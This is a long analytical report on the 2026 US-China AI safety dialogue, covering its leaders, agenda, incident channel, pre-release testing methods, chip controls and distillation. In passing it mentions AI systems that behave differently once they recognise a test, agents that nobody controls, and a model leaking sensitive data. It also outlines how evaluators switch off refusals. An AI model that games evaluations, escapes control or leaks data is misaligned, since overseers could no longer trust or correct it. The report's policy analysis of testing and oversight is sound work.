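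The reported agreement on "minimum guardrails" comes from Trump, who told the American broadcaster NBC after the meeting, "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails," as quoted in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He said that he and Xi had a strong interest in the subject but "didn't get into the definition" of "minimum."

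The headline makes this sound firmer than it was. The two leaders have not discussed what a guardrail is, so they can hardly have agreed to build one, and the Chinese readout does not mention guardrails. The quotations may also be inexact. BigGo Finance converts its figures into yen, which suggests that it drew on a Japanese report, so the quotations may have been translated from English into Japanese and back.

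Still, Trump's tone had changed since September, when he wanted to leave AI exactly where it was. But on the same day in Shenzhen, he said he opposed strong rules meant to "control and suppress SI" and would not allow them. The two statements are compatible if the guardrails he had in mind were very modest, such as the warnings and exchanges of views the governments had already agreed to.

The understanding on humans in military decisions, which Bessent reported the next day, also comes from an American official speaking after the meeting.

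The leaders had reasons to focus on subjects other than AI in Shenzhen. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or export controls, and that both sides might want "something relatively easy" to show results. Chen thought a farm deal could also help Trump at home after Republican losses in the midterm elections.

### Did the November round take place?

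There is no clear evidence that the US and China met again on AI safety in Shenzhen in November. Bessent had said in September that they would, according to Now Finance, and the APEC summit there that month was the obvious occasion because the officials would already be attending. But the published accounts of the summit describe no separate AI session.

Statements from 10 November are confusing because a reader could easily take them to mean that the November round was under way. Bessent spoke that day to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a non-profit organisation. The headline of Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) presents his announcement as a new start, and the Russian agency's Chinese-language report quotes him as saying that, on Trump's instructions, "we have already set about" a new round of AI dialogue with China.

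It more likely referred to the dialogue as a whole, or to preparations. In the same speech, Bessent said the two governments were still setting up the incident channel. Also on 10 November, reporters asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio whether there had been serious discussions on AI guardrails since the last summit. He said there had been conversations "at a technical level", in which each side had heard the other's perspective, but "we don't have anything to announce", according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

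A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the round as upcoming. Caixin did the same on 24 November, five days after the leaders met.

Bessent and He had probably not held a second formal AI session before the Shenzhen summit. Perhaps the best evidence is that China's Commerce Ministry announced a meeting of another new body, the Board of Trade, but no such session. Trump and Xi had also agreed to create the board, which first met by video on 13 November, and the ministry announced that meeting on the day of the summit, as Ng reported. The ministry had publicised the first AI session in September and placed its follow-up within the trade consultations, so it would have had good reason to announce a second.

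The round may have been delayed, perhaps by the chip dispute or a lack of time. The two sides may have held it quietly in the last days of the month. Or they may think something less formal met the commitment, either the technical conversations Rubio mentioned or the leaders' discussion in Shenzhen. Both texts promise only an "exchange", which could include either.

A delay seems most likely, because governments that meet a public deadline normally want credit for it, and neither has claimed any. A delay of a few weeks would not mean much by itself, but the Biden talks show how this can go wrong. Both sides spoke of a next step then too, and neither announced a date.

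### The Miami G20 and the next trade deadline

The two presidents' next chance to discuss AI is the G20 summit near Miami in mid-December. Rubio expected the subject to come up there.

A broad agreement at the G20 looks unlikely. The United States holds the chair and has asked the group not to govern AI, according to Stan, which fits Kratsios's objection to global governance. A private meeting between the two presidents would be a better opportunity to set a new date for the dialogue or open the incident channel. Neither government appears to have announced plans to do either.

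The trade calendar may matter more. The truce now runs until 10 January 2027, and in Shenzhen the leaders agreed to maintain it, according to BigGo Finance. Bessent and He therefore have a reason to talk again around the turn of the year, whatever happens in Florida. A second session could take place then if AI stays within the trade consultations, as China's Commerce Ministry indicated in September, and if the trade talks go well enough for the two men to meet.

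## Who leads the talks, and who is in the room?

Scott Bessent and He Lifeng, both economic officials, lead the AI dialogue. Bessent ran a hedge fund before he became Treasury secretary. He Lifeng used to head China's economic planning commission and now sits on the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body of about two dozen people. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer joined them in New York in September. The Xinhua report carried by China Daily names only these three.

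Neither government appears to have published a fuller list of participants. In 2024 both at least named the ministries and agencies that went to Geneva, so the public knows less about who attended in New York.

### How the two governments chose their delegations

Reuters' sources named Bessent as the American lead in July, but China took longer to decide. According to Quartz, one source expected Beijing to spend a month consulting internally on which ministries to send, and said China wanted technical rather than political talks. Bessent had predicted in May that meetings could start within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to start.

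Two weeks before the session, it was still unclear who would lead the Chinese side. Chen (2026), in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported for Reuters that it could be He Lifeng, Bessent's counterpart by protocol, or Ding Xuexiang, who coordinates China's policy on technology, AI and semiconductors. Ding sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's seven top leaders. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander had passed on a rumour that another Standing Committee member, Cai Qi, might lead, and worried that he would make the first meeting too political.

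In the end, China sent He Lifeng, the simplest choice because he already had to be in New York for the trade talks. As a result, the leader responsible for AI policy did not head the delegation.

It is also unclear whether any technology officials attended. One of Chen's sources thought Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and Yin Hejun, China's science and technology minister, might come. The two had just met at a G20 innovation summit in North Carolina, and Kratsios called the meeting "great". Xinhua's report from New York mentions neither.

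A vice premier is an odd choice for a government that wanted technical talks, though he may have brought specialists who were not named. The approaching summit may also have changed what Beijing needed, because Chen's sources said Chinese officials saw the AI talks as one of the summit's major results. A meeting between engineers would have been harder to present that way.

The best-documented official below the two leads is Liao Min, China's vice finance minister. In May, The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI* summarised a Wall Street Journal report that Bessent was leading the preparations for the United States and that China had so far involved Liao. Liao was an obvious choice because he has worked on the economic talks for years, but his later role in the AI dialogue is uncertain. On 24 August he spoke by video with the US Treasury's under secretary for international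 affairs. Yicai's *廖岷与美国财政部负责国际事务的副部长布朗举行视频通话* (2026) gives a summary of the call that covers the world economy and financial cooperation in the G20 and APEC but doesn't mention AI.

China's foreign ministry, which led in Geneva, has stepped back. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked its spokesperson, Mao Ning, when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao suggested asking China's "competent department", which she did not name, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应* (2026).

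Americans have long complained that China sent the wrong people to Geneva, including Rush Doshi, who led the Biden-era negotiations according to The Decoder. Beijing partly addressed this complaint in 2026 by replacing the diplomat in charge with an economic policymaker, but its team may still be short of technical people.

### How the economic and trade consultations work

The talks that now include AI began before Trump's second term. He Lifeng was already China's lead for economic talks with the United States in November 2023, when he met Janet Yellen, Biden's Treasury secretary, in San Francisco. Liao briefed the press afterwards, as Pekingnology's *China's media briefing after He Lifeng-Janet Yellen meetings* records.

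The current series of talks began in Geneva in May 2025, at the height of the tariff war, and moved to London in June. Later rounds took place in Madrid, Kuala Lumpur and Paris, among other cities, before the eighth in New York. The Kuala Lumpur round produced the arrangement behind the Busan truce, which the two sides have since been extending.

A round usually consists of a day or two of in-person meetings. In Madrid in September 2025, the delegations talked for almost six hours on a Sunday and resumed the next morning, according to Bloomberg's *US-China Talks Head Into Second Day Focused on Trade, TikTok* (2025).

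Between rounds, Bessent and He Lifeng talk by phone or video. On 30 April 2026, two weeks before the Beijing summit, Bessent complained to He about Chinese regulations that reach beyond China's borders and hurt global supply chains, according to ANI's *US Treasury Secy holds talks with Chinese Vice Premier* (2026). Greer took part in a video call on 30 July that lasted more than an hour, according to Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026). The call covered rare earths and farm goods, and the two sides agreed to communicate more before Xi's visit, according to TTNews' *U.S.-China call lays groundwork for upcoming Trump-Xi meeting*.

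The consultations loosely follow the schedule of the leaders' meetings. The New York round took place four days before Xi was due at the White House. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the two sides had agreed to meet again but gave no details, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Four Trump-Xi meetings were planned for 2026, which gave the two sides regular reasons to hold consultations. In a year with fewer leaders' meetings, the consultations and their AI sessions could become less frequent.

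Officials had added outside subjects to these talks before AI. Bloomberg's *Bessent to Talk Trade, TikTok With Chinese Officials in Madrid* (2025) lists national security, money laundering and the video app TikTok on the Madrid agenda. TikTok is the closest precedent, because American officials regarded its Chinese ownership as a security risk and still negotiated over it alongside tariffs. The two sides reached a deal that let the app keep operating in the United States. But that dispute concerned one company and could end with a sale, while managing AI risk is open-ended and requires officials to keep talking after the summit.

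### What AI gains from the trade talks, and what it risks

The main advantage of having He Lifeng and Bessent lead the talks is their access to the two presidents. He is a vice premier, whereas Yang Tao, who led the Chinese side in Geneva, ran one department of the foreign ministry. Bessent is close enough to Trump that he went with him to Shenzhen and explained the results on television the next day. This access helps explain why the leaders adopted the incident channel so quickly.

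Senior backing also affects people outside the meeting. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) that an official dialogue gives a "green light from the top in China". Without that permission, Chinese officials and researchers may hesitate to be the first to discuss AI failures with Americans.

The disadvantage is that the same people must divide their time between AI and trade, and AI may become part of the bargaining. Bessent's public appearances closely mix the two subjects. Phoenix's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reports that his dinner speech on 10 November covered the new trade and investment councils, the tariff cuts and the AI dialogue. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. AsiaOne reported that Bessent discussed military AI, chip sales and tariffs in a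 single television interview ten days later.

A breakdown in the trade talks could also end the AI sessions, even if the two sides did not disagree about AI. That risk is real because the tariff cuts and the future of the truce were still unsettled after Shenzhen. One government could also offer cooperation on AI in return for something else. MacCarthy and Schonander want to rule out such exchanges, for example better chips for China in return for limits on its open-weight models, and would keep export controls out of the AI talks. That is harder when the same two officials are responsible for both the AI dialogue and the wider economic relationship.

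Still, Bessent does not control sales of advanced American chips, which are what China most wants. In May he said that he had no knowledge of approvals to sell Nvidia's H200, one such chip, to China and that the Commerce Department made those decisions, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. That department also issued the November chip restrictions. Bessent had expressed different views on chips from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, though he later played this down and said everyone was following Trump's instructions.

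The division of powers somewhat protects the AI talks, since Bessent can't easily offer chips in them. It could also frustrate the Chinese, who spent much of the Geneva meeting complaining about export controls to US officials who couldn't lift them.

The talks also lack technical expertise. At the Brookings event, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested that the two countries could compare ways of testing AI systems that behave differently once they recognise a test. This behaviour makes it hard to know whether a model is safe, and a finance minister doesn't have the expertise to solve the problem. Before the first session, Paul Triolo, the consultant who had low expectations for it, said that senior Chinese participation would help only if both sides also brought "real cyber, AI, intelligence, and lab-level expertise", according to MacCarthy and Schonander.

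The obvious solution is for Bessent and He Lifeng to open the talks and for specialists to meet regularly under them, which is roughly what MacCarthy and Schonander propose. The September texts do not provide for a technical group. In November, however, Rubio mentioned conversations "at a technical level" without saying who was involved, which suggests that some specialists are already in contact.

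### Why the Treasury leads

The Trump administration does not seem to have explained publicly why the Treasury replaced the National Security Council and the State Department, which led the Geneva delegation. Sputnik reported that Bessent said he was acting on Trump's instructions, but this does not explain why Trump picked him.

The White House probably chose Treasury Secretary Bessent to lead the AI talks because that choice largely determined who would lead for China. American secretaries of state and national security advisers normally deal with Wang Yi, China's foreign minister. If one of them had led the talks, Beijing would probably have turned to the foreign ministry again, and the Americans had found the ministry's officials unproductive in Geneva. Bessent's counterpart is He Lifeng, whom he already knew well.

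The Treasury also had a practical reason to care about AI, since a finance ministry would itself have to deal with an AI-enabled cyberattack on the banking system. After Anthropic announced Mythos, the department worked with the 11 largest American banks to make sure they repaired flaws in their software, according to The Daily Signal. Bessent planned to do the same with smaller banks and said the government was consulting Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

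The usual alternatives were also weaker than under Biden. In May 2025 Trump made Secretary of State Marco Rubio his national security adviser as well, and the White House cut the National Security Council's staff, which would have made it harder for the council to run new talks with China.

The Treasury is still not an obvious choice to handle AI safety, because it does not test frontier models and has no say over how the armed forces use AI. Its secretary, Bessent, said in May that he did not think the talks would be happening if China were ahead in AI, and that the United States would put its own "best practices" and "values" into the rules and spread them to the world. By November he was speaking of an exchange of best practices, which is easier for a Chinese delegation to accept.

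### Where the technical knowledge is

The people who know how to test a model or investigate an attack by AI agents mostly work outside the agencies leading the talks. Little public information exists about their role in the dialogue, and an agency that public records don't mention may still have taken part.

| Body | What it could contribute | Publicly known role in the 2026 talks |
|---|---|---|
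| White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | American AI policy | Kratsios was a possible delegate; no report places him in New York |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US) | Tests of advanced models | None |
| US security agencies, such as the National Security Agency | Knowledge of cyberattacks and foreign models | None |
| Chinese foreign ministry | Diplomacy and policy on global AI governance | Announced the dialogue in May; refers questions about meetings elsewhere |
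| Chinese commerce ministry | Trade policy and export controls | Announced that the first session had taken place, within the trade consultations |
| Chinese science and technology ministry | Research policy and links to scientists | Yin was a possible delegate; no report places him in New York |
| Chinese industry and information technology ministry | Oversight of the technology industry | None, though it took part in Geneva |
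| Cyberspace Administration of China | Regulation of AI services | None, though it took part in Geneva |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Access to leading safety researchers | None |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the closest thing the United States has to an official testing laboratory for frontier models. It is part of the Commerce Department and began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Bessent's plan to compare methods of testing models before release falls within CAISI's work, so a serious exchange on the subject would be difficult without its staff. They have more experience working with allies than with China. MacCarthy and Schonander note that the international network of AI safety institutes, launched in November 2024, did not include China.

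The Americans would also have to decide what they are willing to show China. In June 2026 Trump signed an order creating voluntary cybersecurity reviews of frontier models before their release. By early September the government had not published the criteria, according to Chen. It is hard for American officials to discuss the reviews with China before explaining them to the public at home.

US security agencies probably know the most about AI-enabled attacks, but they also spy on China and have good reason to hide what they can detect. American officials may therefore prefer to consult them beforehand and leave them out of the talks.

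In China, by contrast, too many government bodies have a claim to the subject. Reuters sought comment on the planned session from the foreign, science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission and the internet regulator. None replied immediately. With so many bodies involved, deciding whom to send might take a month.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, would be an especially useful participant for American officials who want to discuss runaway agents. In late August it publicly warned of "extreme AI loss of control risks", a subject that Chinese delegates had reportedly dismissed in Geneva two years earlier.

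The China AI Safety and Development Association may be the best match for CAISI. It brings together Chinese universities and research institutes that work on AI safety, and its founders presented it in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to foreign safety institutes. It does not regulate companies, which limits what it could promise, but its researchers could discuss test methods without appearing to negotiate for the Chinese state.

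Invitations to the talks need careful wording. Participants in an unofficial dialogue in October 2025 pointed out that the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". A Chinese office asked to send someone to talks on AI *anquan* could reasonably choose an expert on censorship or data protection when the Americans expected someone who studies whether models obey instructions.

### What unofficial talks supply

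That warning comes from the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025). The committee and the China-U.S. Green Fund brought former officials, academics and business people to Beijing for a four-day meeting that happened to overlap with the Trump-Xi summit in Busan.

The participants then published recommendations urging both governments to hold official talks on AI safety, beginning with compatible testing methods rather than identical standards. They also proposed a separate high-level dialogue on loss of control among leading laboratories and safety experts, and asked both governments to put more technical experts on their delegations.

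Some of this resembles what officials later did. The governments agreed to hold talks seven months later, and in November 2026 Bessent told the same National Committee that he expected an exchange on how to test models. No public document links this to the committee's advice, and comparing test methods is such an obvious starting point that others, including MacCarthy and Schonander, suggested it too. Several of the bolder ideas are missing from the September texts, including a promise not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres.

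Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, is the clearest link between the unofficial and official talks. He co-chairs another unofficial US-China dialogue, which deals with AI. According to one of Chen's sources, Mundie became an important go-between before the New York session and sounded out Chinese contacts on American proposals.

Officials can't easily do this themselves. If Mundie's contacts disliked an idea, Washington could drop it without having formally offered anything, and Beijing would not have had to refuse. The ideas here were also moving from the American government to the Chinese government through a private citizen. Mundie's role is therefore good evidence that unofficial channels help prepare official talks, but not that their participants set the agenda.

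The two sides also discussed AI guardrails at a Track 1.5 dialogue in Beijing in late August 2026, about three weeks before New York. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who took part, mentioned it on social media.

Longer-running dialogues help participants develop a shared vocabulary and get to know each other. Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, and part of its work has been to agree on what basic terms mean. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023, bring together prominent scientists from China, the West and elsewhere. In March 2024, scientists at a meeting in Beijing proposed red lines for AI, including a ban on systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval.

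The scientists issued another statement in Shanghai in July 2025, calling for human control of advanced AI. Xi used almost the same words in Washington 14 months later, but he didn't need to get them from the scientists, because he and Biden had already affirmed "human control" over nuclear decisions in 2024. The scientists may have helped persuade Chinese officials that the danger is real, which would matter more than the wording, but that kind of influence is rarely documented.

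In public sources, the idea for the incident channel traces back to officials. The Decoder reported that a hotline was among the ideas the two governments were discussing before the May summit, four months before the American proposal in New York. Someone outside government may have suggested it to them first, but hotlines between rival powers are an old idea, and many people could claim credit.

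## What is on the agenda, and what is kept off it?

Neither government appears to have published an agenda for the AI dialogue. In September they promised only to exchange views on "risks and benefits". The topics have come out piecemeal in speeches and interviews, and most of the speakers have been American.

Bessent gave the fullest list of agenda items in his speech of 10 November 2026 to the National Committee on US-China Relations. He expected the two sides to set up the incident channel and to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also said the two countries should "harbor no illusions"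 about their differences. The Yeshiva World's *NO ILLUSIONS* quotes China's ambassador, Xie Feng, telling the same audience that cooperation "may not resolve every challenge" but "none can be resolved without it". In the published quotations, Xie is friendly but does not respond to any item on Bessent's list.

| Subject | Who raised it | Has the other side confirmed it in public? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping powerful models from non-state actors | United States, May 2026 | Partly. Xi spoke in September of stopping people from misusing AI |
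| Testing models before release | United States, November 2026 | Apparently not |
| Human control of the technology | Xi in September, Bessent in November | Yes, in general terms, but not in either September text |
| Benefits of AI | China, May 2026 | Yes. Both September texts mention them |
| Incident channel | United States, September 2026 | Yes, in both September texts |
| Open-weight models | United States, September 2026 | Apparently not |
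| Chip export controls | China, since 2023 | No. The United States kept them out |

Apart from the incident channel, both governments have confirmed only the vaguest items. China may still be willing to discuss the rest, since its officials say little about talks in progress. Chinese trade negotiator Li Chenggang, who also attended the New York session, confirmed that AI had come up and called the talks "not bad", according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

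### Keeping powerful models from non-state actors

The first item the Americans announced was a plan for the two sides to set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful AI models. Lawder reported it for Reuters on 14 May, during the Beijing summit. Five days later, China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, gave the dialogue a loftier purpose, saying he wanted AI to contribute to "the progress of human civilization", according to the news site Domino Theory. Neither government appears to have published a protocol since.

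The cyber skills of Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that had worried Washington that spring, explain much of the timing. Lawder noted that Mythos had exposed major security flaws in software. A model with this skill can find an unreported mistake in a program and write code that exploits it to break in. Finding such flaws used to take rare specialists, most of whom worked for intelligence agencies, security companies or well-organised criminals. Now anyone with access to such a model can search many programs at once. Defenders are at a disadvantage because they have to write a fix and get every user to install it, while an attacker needs only one machine that hasn't been updated.

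In Geneva in 2024, American officials described dangers from AI systems that did not yet exist, and the Chinese reportedly found this theoretical. By May 2026, American officials could point to an existing product. Both governments had something to lose, because banks and hospitals in both countries run software with undiscovered flaws.

Anthropic could decide who used Mythos. But in July the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that matched the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). Bessent says the strongest Chinese models are only "80%, 90% as powerful" as American ones, but a model at that level could still have the capabilities a criminal needs.

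The information the two sides could usefully exchange depends on the kind of model. The developer of a closed model runs it on its own computers, so it can check who its customers are, watch for suspicious requests, close accounts and warn others. Stanciuc cites a report by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that the Americans intended to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. That could mean the internet addresses an attacker used, samples of malicious code or a description of how a criminal group tried to get around a model's refusals. A company could share this information without handing over its model, but doing so would show the other side what the company can detect.

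These measures don't work for an open-weight model. Once people have downloaded it, they can run it on their own machines and retrain it until it stops refusing dangerous requests, and the developer cannot take it back. Because the leading American models are mostly closed and the leading Chinese ones mostly open, a serious agreement on non-state actors would probably require more of Chinese companies than of American ones.

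Bessent believes that Beijing has begun to see the danger. "I think that they didn't realize how powerful their open source models are," he said on *The Axios Show*, according to *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026). He pointed to an incident in which a Kimi model sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. The example is slightly odd, because a leak to an American company shows that Chinese data is exposed rather than that Chinese models are dangerous. Bessent's claim is also an American official's account of what Chinese officials think.

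In the same interview, Bessent said that the New York talks had covered agents that nobody controls and the use of AI by non-state actors for cyber or biological threats. According to Brown, China's spy chief warned in September that opponents could use AI for "cognitive" warfare against the government. So Chinese security officials might count an exile group that writes political material with a chatbot as a non-state actor misusing AI, and the United States could hardly help to stop that. The two governments can more easily agree about a gang that locks up hospital computers or someone who tries to make a pathogen.

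### Testing models before release

Testing is the most technical item on Bessent's list and the one on which outsiders can most easily imagine a useful session. The US government's reviews of new models are still voluntary, but Bessent told Axios that the government reserves the right to step in if a lab goes ahead despite safety concerns, as Brown reports.

A test of cyber ability usually starts with small puzzles, in which testers hide a piece of text in a deliberately insecure program and see whether the model can retrieve it. More realistic tests use a cyber range, an isolated network laid out like a real company's, with staff accounts, servers and security software. Testers give the model a computer on the edge of this network and a goal, such as copying a file from the innermost server. The model has to find a way in, steal passwords and move from machine to machine. Testers record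 how far it gets and how much the attempt costs. They repeat the test many times, since an attacker can also keep trying and may be content with one success in twenty. They often switch off the model's refusals too, to learn what it could do for someone who had found a way around them.

A model's ability to help make a biological weapon is harder to measure because nobody can responsibly test it directly, so testers rely on substitutes. They may ask a model the kind of question that comes up when a laboratory procedure fails and compare its answers with those of experts. They may also run a trial with people who have little training. One group gets the model and an internet connection, the other gets only the internet, and both plan or carry out a task that uses similar skills but harmless microbes. The difference between the groups' results, often called uplift, estimates how much the model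 would help a beginner. Such trials are slow and expensive, and success with a harmless microbe doesn't prove that the same person could make a dangerous one.

Some parts of these tests are much safer to share than others.

| Part of the test | Example | Could the two governments share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Number of attempts, tools provided, whether refusals were off | Yes. It gives away little |
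| Thresholds | The result at which a developer should delay a release | Yes. It shows what a government fears but teaches no attack |
| Scores | How often a model took over the practice network | Perhaps. Scores show how advanced a country's models are |
| Questions and network designs | The exact laboratory problems in the test | Rarely. A developer could train its model to pass, and some questions are hazardous in themselves |
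| Methods for drawing out a model's full ability | Prompts and added software that raise its success rate | Rarely. An attacker could use them too |
| Successful answers | Working attack code or a corrected laboratory procedure | No. This is the dangerous ability itself |

A meeting on the first two rows alone would be worthwhile. If American testers gave a model 100 attempts with its refusals turned off, while Chinese testers gave it five with them on, the same model could be judged dangerous in the United States and safe in China, and each government would misread the other's reassurances.

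The two sides could go further by testing an open-weight model that both can already download. Each could use its own methods and bring the results to the talks. If the results differed, the specialists could work out why without either side sharing a secret model or relying on the other's reported score. That would suit two governments that distrust each other, but neither appears to have proposed it, and it would reveal little about the closed models that worry China most.

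China does not appear to have confirmed in public that it will discuss testing at all.

### Human control

Xi and Bessent both say that humans should stay in control of AI, and the two governments have also applied this principle to weapons. Applying it to civilian AI, officials could compare views on which actions an AI agent should not take without a person's approval, such as moving large sums of money or changing a power station's settings. They could also discuss how to stop an agent that has spread to several computers, and what records a company should keep so that investigators can reconstruct what the agent did.

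The principle is easy to agree on partly because it doesn't specify which humans should be in control. They could be an engineer at the laboratory, the customer who gave the agent its task or a government official, and these people may want different things.

It also doesn't commit either government to slower development. A joint slowdown is off the agenda because both governments had rejected slowing down by September. On *The Axios Show*, Bessent responded to executives who warn that they could lose control of their models by saying, "Well, then they should slow down." Brown reports that he was putting the responsibility on the laboratories.

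Competition with the other country also gives each government a reason to resist limits on AI. Trump told CBS in early November that he was open to guardrails, but not to any that put the United States in "a deep second position", according to The Yeshiva World. He claimed that China had no comparable limits, which is wrong as a general statement because China requires companies to register public chatbots with its internet regulator. But those rules mainly cover the chatbots' output, and Trump may have meant that China does not restrict how powerful a model can be.

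### The benefits of AI

Benefits are on the agenda mainly because of China. In mid-September, days before the New York session, its foreign ministry called for the "open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all", according to Curi and Caputo (2026) in *Scoop*. After the Washington summit, Guo presented the dialogue as a way to spread AI's benefits widely and again called for a central role for the United Nations, Xinhua's Japanese service reported on 28 September. The White House accepted the word "benefits" in its own text. Trump also tends to describe AI as an opportunity, though for American business.

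Civilian uses of AI could be the easiest part of the talks. Specialists could compare how hospitals check an AI diagnosis or how well models forecast floods, and neither side would learn anything dangerous. The two governments could also support training for officials in poorer countries, in line with the UN resolution that China led and the United States co-sponsored in 2024.

"For all" is the difficult part, because Chinese officials can argue that a country cannot share in the benefits of AI if a rival denies it the best chips and models. That argument would bring up the subjects that the Americans want to keep out of the talks.

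### Chip export controls

Greer said after the New York session that the talks had excluded export controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment. Stanciuc notes that this is the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. The US keeps the controls off the agenda because they limit how many advanced chips China can get, and training a frontier model takes an enormous number of them. Bessent has called it "of utmost importance" to stay ahead.

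Analysts disagree about whether chip controls help or harm talks on safety. Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls under Biden, told Politico in May that China sees American interest in talks as a chance to win concessions. He wants tighter controls alongside the talks, so that the United States can choose its own AI rules and then press China to adopt them. Anthropic has made a related argument that if Chinese companies catch up, laboratories in both countries will rush their products out and spend less time making them safe. Domino Theory, which reported both views, also quotes a reply from the consultant Paul Triolo, who wrote that a strategy that portrays Chinese progress as the result of theft and loopholes "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier."

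McGuire and Anthropic are probably right that a close race makes caution harder. But Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that the controls hold back, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Triolo's point is more directly about the talks. A safety exchange needs engineers to be open about their employers' failures, and a Chinese engineer whose employer is under American restrictions has little reason to be.

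American policy in 2026 was less consistent than either side of this argument suggests. In January the Commerce Department began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The H200 is powerful but no longer the most advanced model. By 11 May the department had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable chips from Nvidia's rival AMD to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number the two firms had asked to sell. The figures come from a House committee report described in Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military.

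Few of these chips seem to have reached their buyers. Nvidia described its shipments as limited and said that licensing had taken more than half a year and imposed strict conditions. In November it said it had stopped shipping H200s to China, despite the earlier approvals. Beijing had also hesitated, so US restrictions alone do not explain the stalled sales. Reuters reported in January that Chinese customs authorities had told agents not to let H200s into the country.

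The new American rule of mid-November dealt with another way for Chinese companies to use advanced chips, which is to rent time on them in other countries over the internet. Under the rule, companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil need an American licence to receive advanced chips, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The rule followed a scandal over Nvidia's links with Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese firms. US authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed diverted restricted chips to China.

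The Commerce Department issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026). This is awkward for the AI dialogue because Chinese negotiators now have good reason to think that their counterpart, Bessent, can influence chip policy. In May he could say that chip licences were the Commerce Department's business and that he knew of no H200 approvals. By November his own department, the Treasury, had helped write a chip rule, and he had publicly complained that Commerce was too slow to restrict sales to Megaspeed.

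China responded on 17 November. Guo, speaking for the foreign ministry, called the rule "economic coercion" and said it went against what the two sides had agreed. He accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security to suppress Chinese industry. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States insisted "on going its own way", but also asked for a return to consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither ministry named a specific countermeasure. Trump and Xi were due to meet two days later, and the conditional threat let Beijing protest without spoiling the meeting.

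Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that no more were necessary for older Nvidia chips. He may have meant the remarks partly for Beijing.

### Distillation, open weights and access to American models

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This can reproduce much of the strong model's ability at far lower cost, without access to its parameters. American companies routinely do this with their own models, and the dispute is about doing it to someone else's model without permission.

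OpenAI and Anthropic have complained that foreign competitors harvest large amounts of data from their models, and the US government accuses Chinese developers of "industrial-scale" copying. On 21 July, a few days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, Bessent said the government would examine leading Chinese open-weight models for signs of theft. "We have the ability to sanction them," he told Fox Business. SiliconANGLE noted that such sanctions would be the first aimed directly at Chinese model makers. Axios reported that the administration was considering a complete ban on Chinese open models, but officials distanced themselves from the report.

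China complains more broadly that Washington invokes security to suppress Chinese technology, and that complaint would also apply to sanctions of this kind. It has some force because Chinese open models are cheap and increasingly popular with American businesses, and SiliconANGLE describes them as a threat to the business models of the leading American laboratories. An American warning that these models are unsafe can therefore look to Beijing like an attempt to protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competition.

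Distillation is still a safety concern, because a model trained on a stronger one's answers may pick up its skills without its safeguards, and anyone can use the result if the developer publishes the weights. But distillation also makes cooperation harder. To test a model thoroughly, outsiders have to ask it thousands of difficult questions and keep the answers, which is also how someone would start to copy it. An American lab is unlikely to give Chinese testers that access while it accuses Chinese companies of theft.

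The two governments disagree about open-weight releases but have not excluded them from the talks. In a statement to Axios before the New York session, reported by Curi and Caputo, Bessent said he expected the discussions "to cover both open and closed weight models". The US is concerned about misuse, while China argues that open models put AI within reach of companies and countries that could never afford to build their own, which fits its call for development "for all". The Trump administration says it supports open-source models too, so the two governments are closer in principle than the threats suggest.

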